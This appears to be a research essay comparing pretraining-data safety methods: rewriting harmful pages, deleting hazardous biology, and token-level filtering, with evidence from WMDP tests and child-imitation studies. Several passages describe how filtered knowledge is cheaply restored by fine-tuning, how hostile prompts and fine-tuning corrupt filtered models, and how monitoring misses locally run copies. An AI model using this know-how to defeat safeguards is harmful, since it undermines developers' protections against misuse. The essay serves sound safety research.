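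These instructions are compatible for a page of Nazi propaganda, since students can learn what the Nazis believed and did without reading slogans in their favor. In a dangerous procedure, the knowledge is the harmful content. If the rewriting model keeps the quantities and steps, the know-how stays in the training data. If it drops them, it has deleted the know-how and added a lesson. Sam and colleagues say the rewrites preserve useful domain knowledge while explaining when people may discuss the subject "at a high level". A high-level discussion of bread would mention flour, yeast and an oven, but not the amounts a beginner would need.

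Writing for middle school students probably leads the model to drop technical detail. The published rewrite of the lynching postcard left out the place and the year, and a children's podcast about baking might well leave out the exact quantities. The pipeline may remove more know-how than its stated aim suggests. But this protection would be accidental and uneven, because what survives from each page depends on a fairly small model and a randomly chosen format. The model might also spoil a procedure by copying a number wrongly.

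The rule that every sentence must be safe on its own works better for propaganda than for procedures. A single sentence of propaganda can do harm when someone quotes it, but the know-how in a procedure lies in the combination of sentences. "They wait 90 minutes" is harmless by itself, and so is every other sentence about the dough. A rewrite could therefore follow the rule and still contain the whole recipe.

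A developer might try to avoid the dilemma by keeping the page and falsifying its details. *Deep Ignorance* tested this on scientific papers related to biological threats. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two sets of corrupted papers, replacing names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones in the first set and much of the content with high school cell biology in the second. The researchers then mixed these documents into the last stage of pretraining.

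Training on the corrupted papers gave no convincing improvement over deletion alone, and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology questions. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models guess well on multiple-choice tests, and that the false details were too disconnected to form coherent wrong beliefs. Falsified papers could also mislead legitimate users, so the approach would be unattractive even if it worked.

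### Pages that never reach the rewriting model

Much technical know-how may stay in the training data because nothing flags it for rewriting. Under the rubric that Maini and colleagues published, a text's score depends mainly on its language, its themes and whether it encourages or teaches harmful acts. The rubric has no separate item for technical detail that could help with a weapon. An openly criminal manual should score 5, and the pipeline would turn it into a refusal, but a soberly written virology paper might score 0 and stay unchanged.

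This is an inference from the rubric, because Maini and colleagues don't report how such papers scored. Checking a typical paper against the main items gives the following picture:

| What raises a text's score | Would a sober virology paper contain it? |
|---|---|
| Profanity, insults or slurs | No |
| Sexual or violent themes | No |
| Encouragement of violence or self-harm | No |
| Mentions of weapons or crimes | Seldom |
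| Medical advice that could lead to harm | Seldom, since papers report findings and rarely advise readers |
| Instruction in illegal or harmful actions | Possibly, if the grader counts a description of laboratory methods |

The rubric does give "WMD" (weapons of mass destruction) as an example of a reason for a score, and a capable grader might apply that label to an alarming paper. One of the graders that Maini and colleagues tried gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten, so some papers might also get a high score by mistake, but a developer can't rely on that to catch the dangerous ones.

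The training data for the smaller classifiers makes them more likely to miss technical know-how. To supply more harmful examples, Maini and colleagues added 3,000 posts from 4chan, 3,000 examples from a collection of toxic statements and 3,000 toxic comments. Classifiers trained on such text will mostly learn to recognize abuse. The final combination of two classifiers caught 95% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher. However, GPT-4o-mini had used the same rubric, so this figure doesn't measure what the rubric misses.

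A filter designed to remove hazardous biology selects very different pages. The one in *Deep Ignorance* starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms, including ordinary ones like "viral evolution" and "vertebrate cells", and flags documents that contain at least two of them. In the data for the last stage of pretraining, most of the removed documents came from a collection of scientific papers or from the general web. Random samples of the removed papers were mostly about biomedicine, public health and virology, and included a short review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease.

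The filter was trained mainly on scientific papers, so it was bound to flag more of them, and it also removed many harmless pages, including a news report about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic. Still, its results show that searching for hazardous biology has little in common with searching for bad language. If Maini and colleagues added technical hazards to their rubric, their pipeline would catch more of these papers, but it would then have to keep or drop their technical details.

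### How restating a fact can strengthen it

A rewrite that keeps the facts could make them easier for a model to retrieve, because models often recall a fact better after reading it in several forms. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) demonstrated this in *Physics of Language Models* with 100,000 invented people. Each person had a six-sentence biography that gave their date and city of birth, university, major, employer and place of work. They pretrained small models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked them about the other half.

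When each person had only one biography and the facts always came in the same order, the models could recite the text but sometimes answered almost none of the questions correctly. Larger models, longer pretraining and different fine-tuning settings didn't fix this. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers gave each person several differently worded biographies or shuffled the sentences.

The cause seems to be how a model stores the facts. If an employer's name always follows the same four sentences, the model can use all of that text as a cue, and may not recall the answer when a question contains only the person's name. When the wording and order vary, the name is the most reliable cue. Probes of the models' internal activity fit this explanation. After training on varied biographies, the models stored a person's details almost entirely in the representation of the name, whereas after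 training on single biographies the details were spread across the text.

When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on several biographies of some people and one of everyone else, the models answered more questions correctly about the people with one biography than when everyone had only one. If the same thing happens with technical subjects, rewriting some papers in a field could make a model better at using facts from the rest.

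Including questions and answers in pretraining had a similar effect. When the researchers mixed the biographies with questions about half of the people from the start, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. For more realistic biographies written by the language model Llama, the figure was 77.7%. Some reframed pages also use questions and answers, such as a child asking a parent about a difficult subject. This format might help a model retrieve the facts in the parent's answers.

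Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers rewrite important but rare information before pretraining. They say a model the size of Llama 7B is good enough to do this and doesn't need to know the subject. Maini and colleagues used a model of nearly the same size, so their safety measure closely resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's method for strengthening knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* also includes prompts for turning scientific papers into graduate lectures and exams as extra training data. The lecture prompt specifies a conversational tone and clear explanations of difficult ideas, much like a prompt for a teacher's script, but it also requires the model to keep every technical term and number.

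Later work applied the idea to real documents. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) presents EntiGraph, a method that picks out the people, things and ideas in a small set of texts and has GPT-4 write new passages about how they are related. It turned 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million. Training a model on the new text improved its accuracy 80% as much as giving it the sources while it answered. Simply rephrasing the sources worked much less well, because additional versions soon added little. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the same results.

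These findings don't mean that every reframed page strengthens dangerous knowledge. If a developer replaces a page with a single rewrite, the model is still trained on only one version of its facts. It is trained on more versions if the developer rewrites the page several times or also keeps the original, as Maini and colleagues seem to have done with some of the pages they tagged as harmful. Extra versions should have the largest effect on rare facts, since well-known ones already appear in many wordings. A malicious user would also have the most trouble finding rare facts elsewhere.

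### How well can a test measure hazardous knowledge?

Researchers usually test whether a model has kept dangerous biology knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a set of multiple-choice questions introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). WMDP stands for "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy". To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the experts who wrote the questions asked about precursors, neighbors and components of hazardous information. If the dangerous procedure were baking bread, such questions might ask what yeast feeds on, how people make pizza dough, or why bakers knead.

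A model that fails these questions probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too, but one that answers them correctly may know only the background. The *Beam Model Technical Report* adds that the chemistry part of the test doesn't measure whether a model would give hazardous help in conversation or could use its knowledge in a multi-step task.

A model can also get many of the answers right without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. The researchers showed three models the answers without the questions, and each picked the right one at least half the time. They then made a harder version of the test by removing the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three models got right. In another version, the model never sees the four options together, and its answer is the option it gives the highest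 probability after adjusting for length.

| Model | All questions | Without the guessable questions | Without seeing the options together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.9% | 53.7% | 38.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 66.4% | 56.5% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

All four models did much worse on the harder versions. The standard version also leaves little room to measure further gains in larger models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists scores between 78% and 86% on it for four open models.

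Having models write their own answers is closer to real use than multiple choice. Lee and colleagues, who studied marking hazardous sentences with a special token, gave a 14-billion-parameter model the WMDP-Bio questions in both forms. It got 79.2% right with options and 42.7% right without them.

Written answers have another advantage, because a wrong answer can still contain something useful to an attacker, which a test that counts only correct answers would miss. Lee and colleagues had three language models check each reply for details such as procedures, quantities or materials, and counted a reply if at least one of them found any. A model treated with an unlearning method, which edits the weights to remove knowledge, answered 91.2% of the questions incorrectly, but 13.8% of its replies still contained such details, compared with 45.0% for the untreated model.

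### Has anyone tested a model trained on reframed text?

Nobody appears to have published a test of hazardous technical knowledge in a model trained on reframed web text. Neither *Safety Pretraining* nor the follow-up on timing reports a WMDP score. The claim that reframing leaves weapons-relevant knowledge in place is therefore an inference from how procedures and training work. The opposite claim, that rewriting for children removes such knowledge, hasn't been tested directly either.

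Running WMDP-Bio on the existing models might not be very informative. The models from *Safety Pretraining* scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, so they may know too little biology for any treatment to make a visible difference.

General fact tests suggest that rewrites can preserve some facts, but the results conflict. In *Safety Pretraining*, adding rewrites to the safest pages slightly lowered the score on the trivia test TriviaQA. In the study by Sam and colleagues, a model that read rewrites and refusals from the start scored 12.7% on TriviaQA, versus 6.0% for a model that read only safe pages. The score was 10.0% when the rewrites and refusals were introduced after 20% of training, and 5.8% when they were introduced after 60%. Part of the difference may come from the refusals and moral lessons, or from other changes in the mixture of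 texts. Trivia scores are also weak evidence about procedures, since a model can learn who wrote a novel from one short sentence.

*Deep Ignorance* reports further tests on two of the models from *Safety Pretraining*, the ordinary model and a filtered one, but neither was trained on rewrites. The tests measured whether the models would comply with harmful requests and didn't cover biology knowledge. The experiment with invented drugs comes closer to showing that know-how survives rewriting, because rewriting the dangerous facts left more risk than deleting them, but its models were tiny.

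The special token that Lee and colleagues placed before hazardous sentences is also similar to reframing, since it changes a sentence's context but not its content. Their finished model still had hazardous knowledge, which the researchers could elicit by supplying the token. In one experiment, they varied the share of correct answers among the hazardous examples from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing dangerous questions without also refusing harmless ones about viruses (a correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs). A company that keeps its weights private might therefore prefer a model that retains hazardous knowledge but is trained not to share it.

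But Lee and colleagues trained their models directly on the hazardous answers, which a reframing pipeline wouldn't do. A more direct test could use invented, harmless procedures. Researchers would train one model on the original instructions, another on warnings that keep every step, and a third on warnings that only describe the subject. They would ask each model to write out the full procedure and compare the answers with those of a model trained on none of these texts.

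### What written instructions leave out

Even a complete procedure may not be enough for a beginner. A beginner whose recipe calls for kneading dough until it is smooth and elastic may not know what that feels like. Laboratory work relies heavily on similar tacit skills, such as keeping samples free of contamination or seeing at a glance whether cells are healthy.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomized trial of whether language models help novices do complex biology in a real laboratory. Novices with access to the models were no more likely to finish the main sequence of three tasks, but so few people in either group finished it that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Exploratory analyses suggested that the models helped people start the procedures and get further through them.

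Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what a healthy culture looks like. The result also casts doubt on predictions based on benchmarks, many of which use technical questions that a novice wouldn't know how to ask. The researchers suggest that the result may also be due to participants having too little training in using the models. Current models are far more capable than the mid-2025 models in the trial, so a new trial might well find a larger effect.

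Work at a computer needs much less manual skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) examines this kind of work. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks. A novice who succeeds at such tasks may still be unable to do the matching laboratory work, and a model's help may still be useful for planning laboratory work that the novice fails to carry out.

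The need for tacit skill limits the danger of know-how that survives rewriting, but it protects less against experts than against novices. A novice with a full set of instructions may still fail in the lab. If a trained biologist has the manual skill and lacks only one uncommon detail, a rewrite that keeps that detail could be enough.

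## Why does deletion work better against know-how than against toxicity?

Deleting a technical page instead of rewriting it removes the uncommon details an expert might need. *Deep Ignorance* found that deleting such pages can leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge. Deleting harmful text in general has worked less well. In *Safety Pretraining*, the model trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than the model trained on raw web text.

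### Withholding biology from a model

For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from their list of biology keywords. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in the last stage, which uses more scientific text.

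A third model used the same keyword filter for the main part of training and a milder filter for the last stage. In that stage, a classifier checked the documents that the keywords had flagged and approved about half, so only 5.0% were removed. The researchers replaced the documents they removed, so the filtered models weren't trained on less data.

They then gave the models WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test of background knowledge related to biological weapons:

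| Model | All questions | Without the guessable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Keyword filter throughout | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Keyword filter, with the classifier in the last stage | 41.2% | 33.9% |

Guessing scores 25%, so on the harder set of questions the filters removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. The filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't see the four options together. Part of the remaining advantage in the table may therefore come from test-taking tricks that don't require any biology.

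The filtered models kept their general abilities. The model with the milder filter scored 44.7% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, against 45.7% for the unfiltered model, and did as well or slightly better on three tests of common sense and reading. To check whether filtering had only made the models less familiar with exam questions, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents with the hazardous biology removed. Both gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap between them stayed the same.

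The filtered models also resisted relearning the removed subject during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of papers about it, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring any of the knowledge back, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text.

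### Rare facts and common habits

*Deep Ignorance* offers a speculative explanation for why deletion worked here but not against toxicity. Scientific and engineering knowledge is precise, and a model gets it from a small subset of its training documents, so removing those documents removes its only source. Propensities such as writing toxic text, trying to comply with harmful requests or following a set of principles don't require precise knowledge. A model can produce them from what it learns in almost any documents, so they come back easily. The idea that a model has to understand bad behavior to avoid it may still hold for propensities.

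A rough calculation shows why rarity could matter. In tests, the keyword list caught about 98% of the documents on the target subject. Suppose that a technical detail appears in 200 documents and a hostile tone in 50 million. A filter that misses 2% of each leaves four documents with the detail and a million with the tone. A million are probably more than enough for a model to learn the tone, since models form a working representation of hostility early in pretraining. The model can also learn about hostility from novels, court reports and arguments about football, which no sensible filter would remove.

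To test its explanation, *Deep Ignorance* used two models from *Safety Pretraining*, the ordinary one and one trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. It applied several kinds of attack and counted how often each model gave a harmful answer to 250 held-out requests. On average, the filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and one kind of hostile prompt worked substantially better on it than on the ordinary model. Circuit breaking protected both models, so it was possible to defend against these requests.

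The result fits the hypothesis, but the two experiments differed in several other ways. The *Safety Pretraining* models have 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 6.9 billion in the other experiment, and were already trained as assistants. The experiments also used different filters, and one counted correct answers about biology while the other counted compliance. A cleaner test would remove toxic text from one model's training data and hazardous biology from that of an otherwise identical model, then measure how much fine-tuning it takes to bring each back.

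The failure of the falsified biology papers in *Deep Ignorance* also makes sense if deletion works by removing a source. A model can't learn anything from a deleted paper, but it still learns the field's vocabulary and which terms belong together from a corrupted one. The researchers tried something similar on the *Safety Pretraining* models, using answers that complied with harmful requests but got the substance wrong, and this was also largely ineffective.

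### Deleting words instead of pages

Hazardous knowledge can take up only part of a document. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English pages that quoted a sentence or two of it. A filter that works on whole pages must either keep the French or remove the English along with it.

They therefore deleted individual tokens. They wanted to remove knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version of the method, the model still reads these tokens but isn't trained to predict them, as in masked SLUNG. The other version also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

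They measured the effect by how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about a seven-thousandth of the normal amount when placeholders replaced the tokens and about a thirtieth when whole documents were deleted. Both kinds of deletion had a larger effect on larger models. The model trained with tokens deleted could still produce medical words but rarely used them correctly, as in an answer that began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

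One might expect such a model to be hard to control on medical topics, since models that have read little toxic text are worse at recognizing it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The results depended on the method of deletion:

| Pretraining | Refusals of new medical questions | Refusals of ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
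| Medical tokens replaced by placeholders | About twice as many as the unfiltered model | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens visible but left out of the loss | Slightly fewer than the unfiltered model | Almost none |
| Whole medical documents deleted | Only slightly more frequent than its refusals of ordinary questions | Many |

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows almost nothing about, and may even learn this more easily than a model that knows the subject. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model trained without toxic text has still read most toxic words in other contexts, which would explain why deletion makes toxic text harder to recognize but not medical text. Consistent with this, simple probes on the filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar.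 This effect would therefore be little help to a developer who wants a model to discuss strokes but not viruses.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on actual weapons topics. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) deleted documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and retrained a medium-sized model from scratch. Its score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. It showed no significant drop in ordinary chemistry and biology, code or prose. The effect was weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to remove.

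A filter's accuracy on test documents may not predict how well it works on real training data. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers on documents written by a language model. The most accurate one took too much computation to run on everything, so they tried using it to recheck what a less demanding classifier had flagged. The resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

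*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) reports the same trend with size in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the subjects the filter had removed and stayed small on everything else. A larger unfiltered model uses its extra capacity to learn more about those subjects, while a filtered one has no material on them to learn from.

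The trend might reverse in much larger models. Rathi and Radford point out that a capable enough model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. The four documents left in the 200-document calculation might then be enough. None of these experiments used models close to the size of today's leading ones, so they can't rule this out.

### How long does the ignorance last?

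The hypothesis explains why a model doesn't regain withheld knowledge on its own. But someone who has the model's weights can still teach it the missing subject, and two studies from late 2026 found that this can take surprisingly little effort.

Protein language models are an unusually clean test of deletion because their training data has no tone, stance or voice. They learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as a chatbot learns from words, and biologists use them to predict what a mutation will do. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data.

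The results support the first half of the hypothesis. With ordinary training, the largest model's predictions about viral mutations were better than the smallest model's by 0.196 on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect. With viral proteins removed from the training data, the improvement was only 0.071. For non-viral proteins, the two improvements were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231. Removing only some families of virus mostly made the models worse at those families and not at others.

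But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost less than $80 in computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning run as long as those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data.

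Getting that data may be the harder part. Most protein sequences are public, but hazardous text is scattered, and an expert has to select it. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the documents and questions for the WMDP tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they contain only fairly harmless background knowledge. A filter may therefore stop someone who lacks expertise but would be less of an obstacle to a team of trained biologists.

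Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether a developer could make relearning harder. They deleted the most medical fifth of their training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the deleted documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. SLUNG's unlikelihood penalty is similar. The table gives *DETER*'s results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered model at predicting the correct answers to exam questions, so a higher number means more damage.

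| Method | Damage to medicine | Damage to biology | Medical tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Deleting tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Deleting documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Deleting documents, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

Suppression made the knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than deletion alone, and it did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than deleting tokens or unlearning. The advantage over deletion alone was only threefold in the smallest, 113-million-parameter model, so suppression seems to work better in larger models. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data, and every method failed within the range that the researchers tested.

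In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, 100,000 tokens undid deletion, while in *Deep Ignorance* it took 305 million to challenge it. The difference is probably mainly due to how recovery was measured. Glarou and Jaggi counted deletion as undone once a model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so some of the recovery may just reflect learning how medical papers are written. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer questions, which takes more than familiarity with the style. The models also differed in size, and medicine is a far broader subject than the biology of weapons.

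The success of suppression also complicates the explanation. If knowledge were hard to recover only because the model had never been trained on the documents, training on them in reverse shouldn't help. Glarou and Jaggi don't know why it does, and leave open whether the suppressed models contain less knowledge or organize it differently.

### Getting the knowledge from elsewhere

A model can use a fact in its prompt even if it never learned that fact in training. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the right abstract with the question, so they could still read and use a scientific text despite lacking the facts.

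Most assistants can now search the web, so this is a serious gap. The researchers argue it's smaller than it looks, because someone with a search tool could find the paper without the model's help. That holds for simple lookups, but a model could explain a difficult paper to someone who wouldn't have understood it. Circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using hazardous text in the prompt, so the two methods complement each other. No combination the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text at the same time.

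Deletion could still make misuse easier to notice. A model with knowledge of a subject can answer at once, whereas a model without it has to look things up and reason at length. Rathi and Radford argue that this gives monitoring software much more to examine. The advantage applies only when a company runs the model itself, since nobody monitors the copies that other people run on their own computers.

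A model might also work out a missing fact from general science. Tiny models did this in the experiment with invented drugs by working backward from harmless sentences. Maiwald and colleagues found a less artificial case when they fine-tuned their largest filtered protein model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. This closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model on viral mutations in one set of tests and 33% in another. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so the missing data still mattered.

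How well a model can work out a deleted fact depends on the fact. The boiling point of a mixture follows at least roughly from general chemistry, but a model can't deduce which of 40 similar strains behaved unexpectedly in an experiment. It has to read the result or guess, so deletion should work best for facts of this kind. Models that reason better can presumably work out more of what was deleted, and today's leading models reason far better than any in these experiments.

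Researchers could study this using a model with a much larger gap in its training data. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1931. Researchers could ask it about later discoveries and count how many it can derive from the earlier science it knows.

### What deletion costs other users

Documents that could help someone misuse biology also help doctors, vaccine researchers and students. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine" and the name of a cancer caused by a common virus. In two tests, only 44% and 58% of the documents that the list flagged were about the target subject. The filtered models score well on MMLU, but few of its questions concern virology or public health, so the scores are a poor measure of how much useful knowledge filtering removed.

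Glarou and Jaggi's results are clearer because they measured the neighboring subject, biology, separately. Every method in their table made the model worse at it, although it wasn't the target. Rathi and Radford also found a slight loss in biology, but none in other sciences. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in either chemistry or biology, perhaps because their filter had a narrower target and removed less of what the model knew.

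Models trained without a subject can also mislead people. When asked about dry lips, one model trained without medical tokens answered fluently that they can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A user can't tell that the developer removed the subject. Training the model to say that it can't help with a topic would reduce this danger, and the refusal experiment suggests that this can work.

Developers could also keep the knowledge and restrict who gets it. Roland and colleagues add small modules to a model and train it so that text about virology, for example, mostly changes the virology module. The developer can then switch the module on for a vaccine laboratory and remove it for everyone else. Without the module, the model performs much like one trained on filtered data and resists relearning about as well. *Deep Ignorance* suggests a simpler version, in which the developer runs a filtered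 model and gives only trusted users a database of the missing material. Both approaches require the developer to check who its users are. Neither helps researchers who rely on freely available models, unless the developer publishes the module too.

### Is it knowledge that matters, or rarity?

The hypothesis is that deletion can remove harmful knowledge but not harmful propensities. Some of the evidence doesn't fit, because deletion also changes what a model does by default. Longpre and colleagues halved toxic output by deleting toxic text from C4, and Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices by filtering out discussion of AI.

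However, the change may not survive later training. Tice and colleagues also compared filtered and unfiltered models that were both trained on extra stories about well-behaved AI. Filtering gave the base models a small additional benefit, but most of the difference disappeared after the models were trained as assistants. Assistant training includes thousands of examples of how to behave, so it can replace a habit from pretraining, whether good or bad. It rarely includes any virology, so a gap in that knowledge remains. This could explain much of the contrast between knowledge and propensity.

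Experiments on fine-tuning data give mixed results. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained models on invented records of AI agents at work, some of which took harmful actions. Removing those actions from the records didn't prevent the models from learning to be misaligned. The model that wrote the records had instructions to misbehave, so the tendency seems to be spread through them, perhaps in the choice of tools or the order of steps, rather than contained in a single passage that could be deleted.

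By contrast, *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports that a developer can sometimes find and remove the cause. It used a forecasting method to pick out the conversations in an ordinary chat dataset that were likely to make a model misbehave. An existing moderation filter had passed these conversations as harmless. Removing them often reduced misalignment. On a multiple-choice test, it worked at least as well as the alternatives for all four models. One alternative was discarding half the data at random, so the benefit didn't come from having less data.

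Deletion seems to work better when a behavior comes from a few documents that a filter can find. Precise facts usually do and general attitudes usually don't, but there are exceptions both ways. Ducky's habit of discouraging friendship was a propensity, but it came from 1,000 documents, and models that weren't trained on them never picked it up. Knowing how to write a persuasive paragraph or a working computer program, however, comes from so many pages that no developer could delete them all and still have a useful product.

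The details of a particular software flaw may appear in only a few reports, so a filter could withhold them. But the general skill of finding flaws comes largely from learning to program and repair software, so deleting reports of known attacks would probably do little to stop a strong programmer, human or AI, from discovering new attacks.

Removing opinions is possible, but harder than removing facts. According to *Position* (2026), which warns that safety methods could serve censors, keyword filters can remove specific facts and historical events fairly easily. Removing a viewpoint requires a filter that can identify meaning rather than just keywords, and better language models are making such filters easier to build. As these filters improve, developers may be able to remove attitudes that are too widespread for today's filters to catch, and a government could use the same tools to remove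 a political opinion.

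## Do studies of children and violent media support the analogy?

A developer who can't filter an attitude out of the training data can try to teach a model about it instead. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues compare their way of doing this to how children grow up. Children first see mostly safe material, later talk about hard subjects in "structured classroom discussions", and also learn to avoid hostile situations and bad influences. The model's equivalents are the safest web pages, the rewrites and the refusals, respectively.

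The analogy needs checking because a model doesn't learn the way a pupil does. Its appeal is that most people learned about massacres and fraud at school without committing either. Psychologists have studied for more than 60 years whether children copy violence they see, and whether the way a film or program presents the violence makes a difference. Little of this research concerns classroom lessons, but some of it distinguishes what children learn from what they do.

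### What children learned from an attack on a doll

*Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models* (Bandura, Ross and Ross, 1961) reports the best-known experiment, which involved 72 children from Stanford University's nursery school. A third of the children saw an adult play with a construction toy for about a minute and then attack an inflatable doll called Bobo. The adult sat on the doll and punched its nose, hit it with a mallet, kicked it around the room, and said things like "Sock him in the nose". Another third saw an adult play quietly and ignore the doll. The rest saw no adult model.

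The experimenter then slightly annoyed all the children by letting them start playing with some attractive toys and then taking the toys away. Each child went to a different room, which contained a smaller Bobo doll and other toys but not the adult. Of the 24 children who had seen the attack, 22 copied some of the adult's unusual acts. About 70% of the other children showed no imitation.

The children copied more than the violence. About a third of those who had seen the attack also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, such as "He sure is a tough fella", which no other child did. The copying was fairly specific. Watching the attack didn't increase ordinary punching of the doll or aggressive play with toy guns, though the children who saw it did show more of some other kinds of aggression than those who had watched the quiet adult.

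In 1965, Bandura tested whether it matters what happens to the attacker. The textbook chapter *The Bobo Doll Studies & Media Violence* describes two of the endings. In one, a second adult praised the attacker as a strong champion and gave them candy and soft drinks. In the other, the second adult called the attacker a bully and spanked them with a rolled-up magazine. A third group of children saw no consequences.

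*Albert Bandura*, a teaching text from the University of Texas at El Paso, reports that when the children could play freely with the doll, those who had seen the attacker punished imitated the attack less than the other two groups. The experimenters then offered every child stickers and juice for each act they could reproduce, and the difference disappeared. The children who had seen the punishment had learned as much as the others but had held back.

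### Acquisition and performance

Bandura took this as evidence that acquiring a behavior is separate from performing it. Older theories held that children learn to imitate only when somebody rewards them for imitating. In *Social Learning Theory* (1971), Bandura argues that people learn a behavior at least roughly before they perform it, and that rewards mostly affect whether they use what they have learned. He points out that one can often test the learning separately, for example by asking someone who has watched another person solve a maze to describe the turns.

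*Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication* (Bandura, 2001) lists four processes behind imitation. People have to notice what someone does, remember it, be able to reproduce it, and have a reason to do so. The first three together make up something close to capability, and the fourth is closer to propensity. In these terms, seeing the attacker punished lowered the children's propensity to attack the doll but not their capability. Preference training had a similar effect on GPT-2, which wrote fewer insults although the neurons that promote them had hardly changed.

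But it is harder to measure what a model has already learned than what a child has. The stickers and juice gave the children a reason to attack the doll but no information about how to do it, so the unusual acts they performed must have come from what they had watched. A prompt full of sample scams, or fine-tuning on scams, gives a model information about how to write one as well as a reason to. If a model writes a good scam only after such treatment, the test doesn't show that it could have done so before.

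The school math problems in *Safety Pretraining* come closer to the stickers. Training on them weakened the models' refusals without teaching anything about harmful requests, so any harmful answers the models then gave drew on earlier training. Researchers could use the same approach to test whether reframing removes a capability, measuring the quality of the answers as well as how often the model complies.

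Performance also covers less than propensity. Bandura's first experiment recorded what each child did during 20 minutes in one room, whereas a model's propensity covers its behavior across many situations. A single test session could easily have missed the bad behavior that a teaching context brought out in the insecure-code models.

### Does it matter how a program presents violence?

If a spanking with a magazine can change what children do, then counting the violent acts in a program isn't enough to judge its risk. *National Television Violence Study, Volume 1* (1997) therefore recorded the context of violence in about 2,500 hours of American television, covering 2,693 programs on 23 channels. UCSB, the University of California campus in Santa Barbara, whose researchers did much of the work, reports these findings:

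- In 73% of violent scenes, nobody punished the attacker.
- 84% of violent programs showed no long-term harm from the violence.
- By the end of a program, bad characters had met with punishment 62% of the time, and good characters only 15%.
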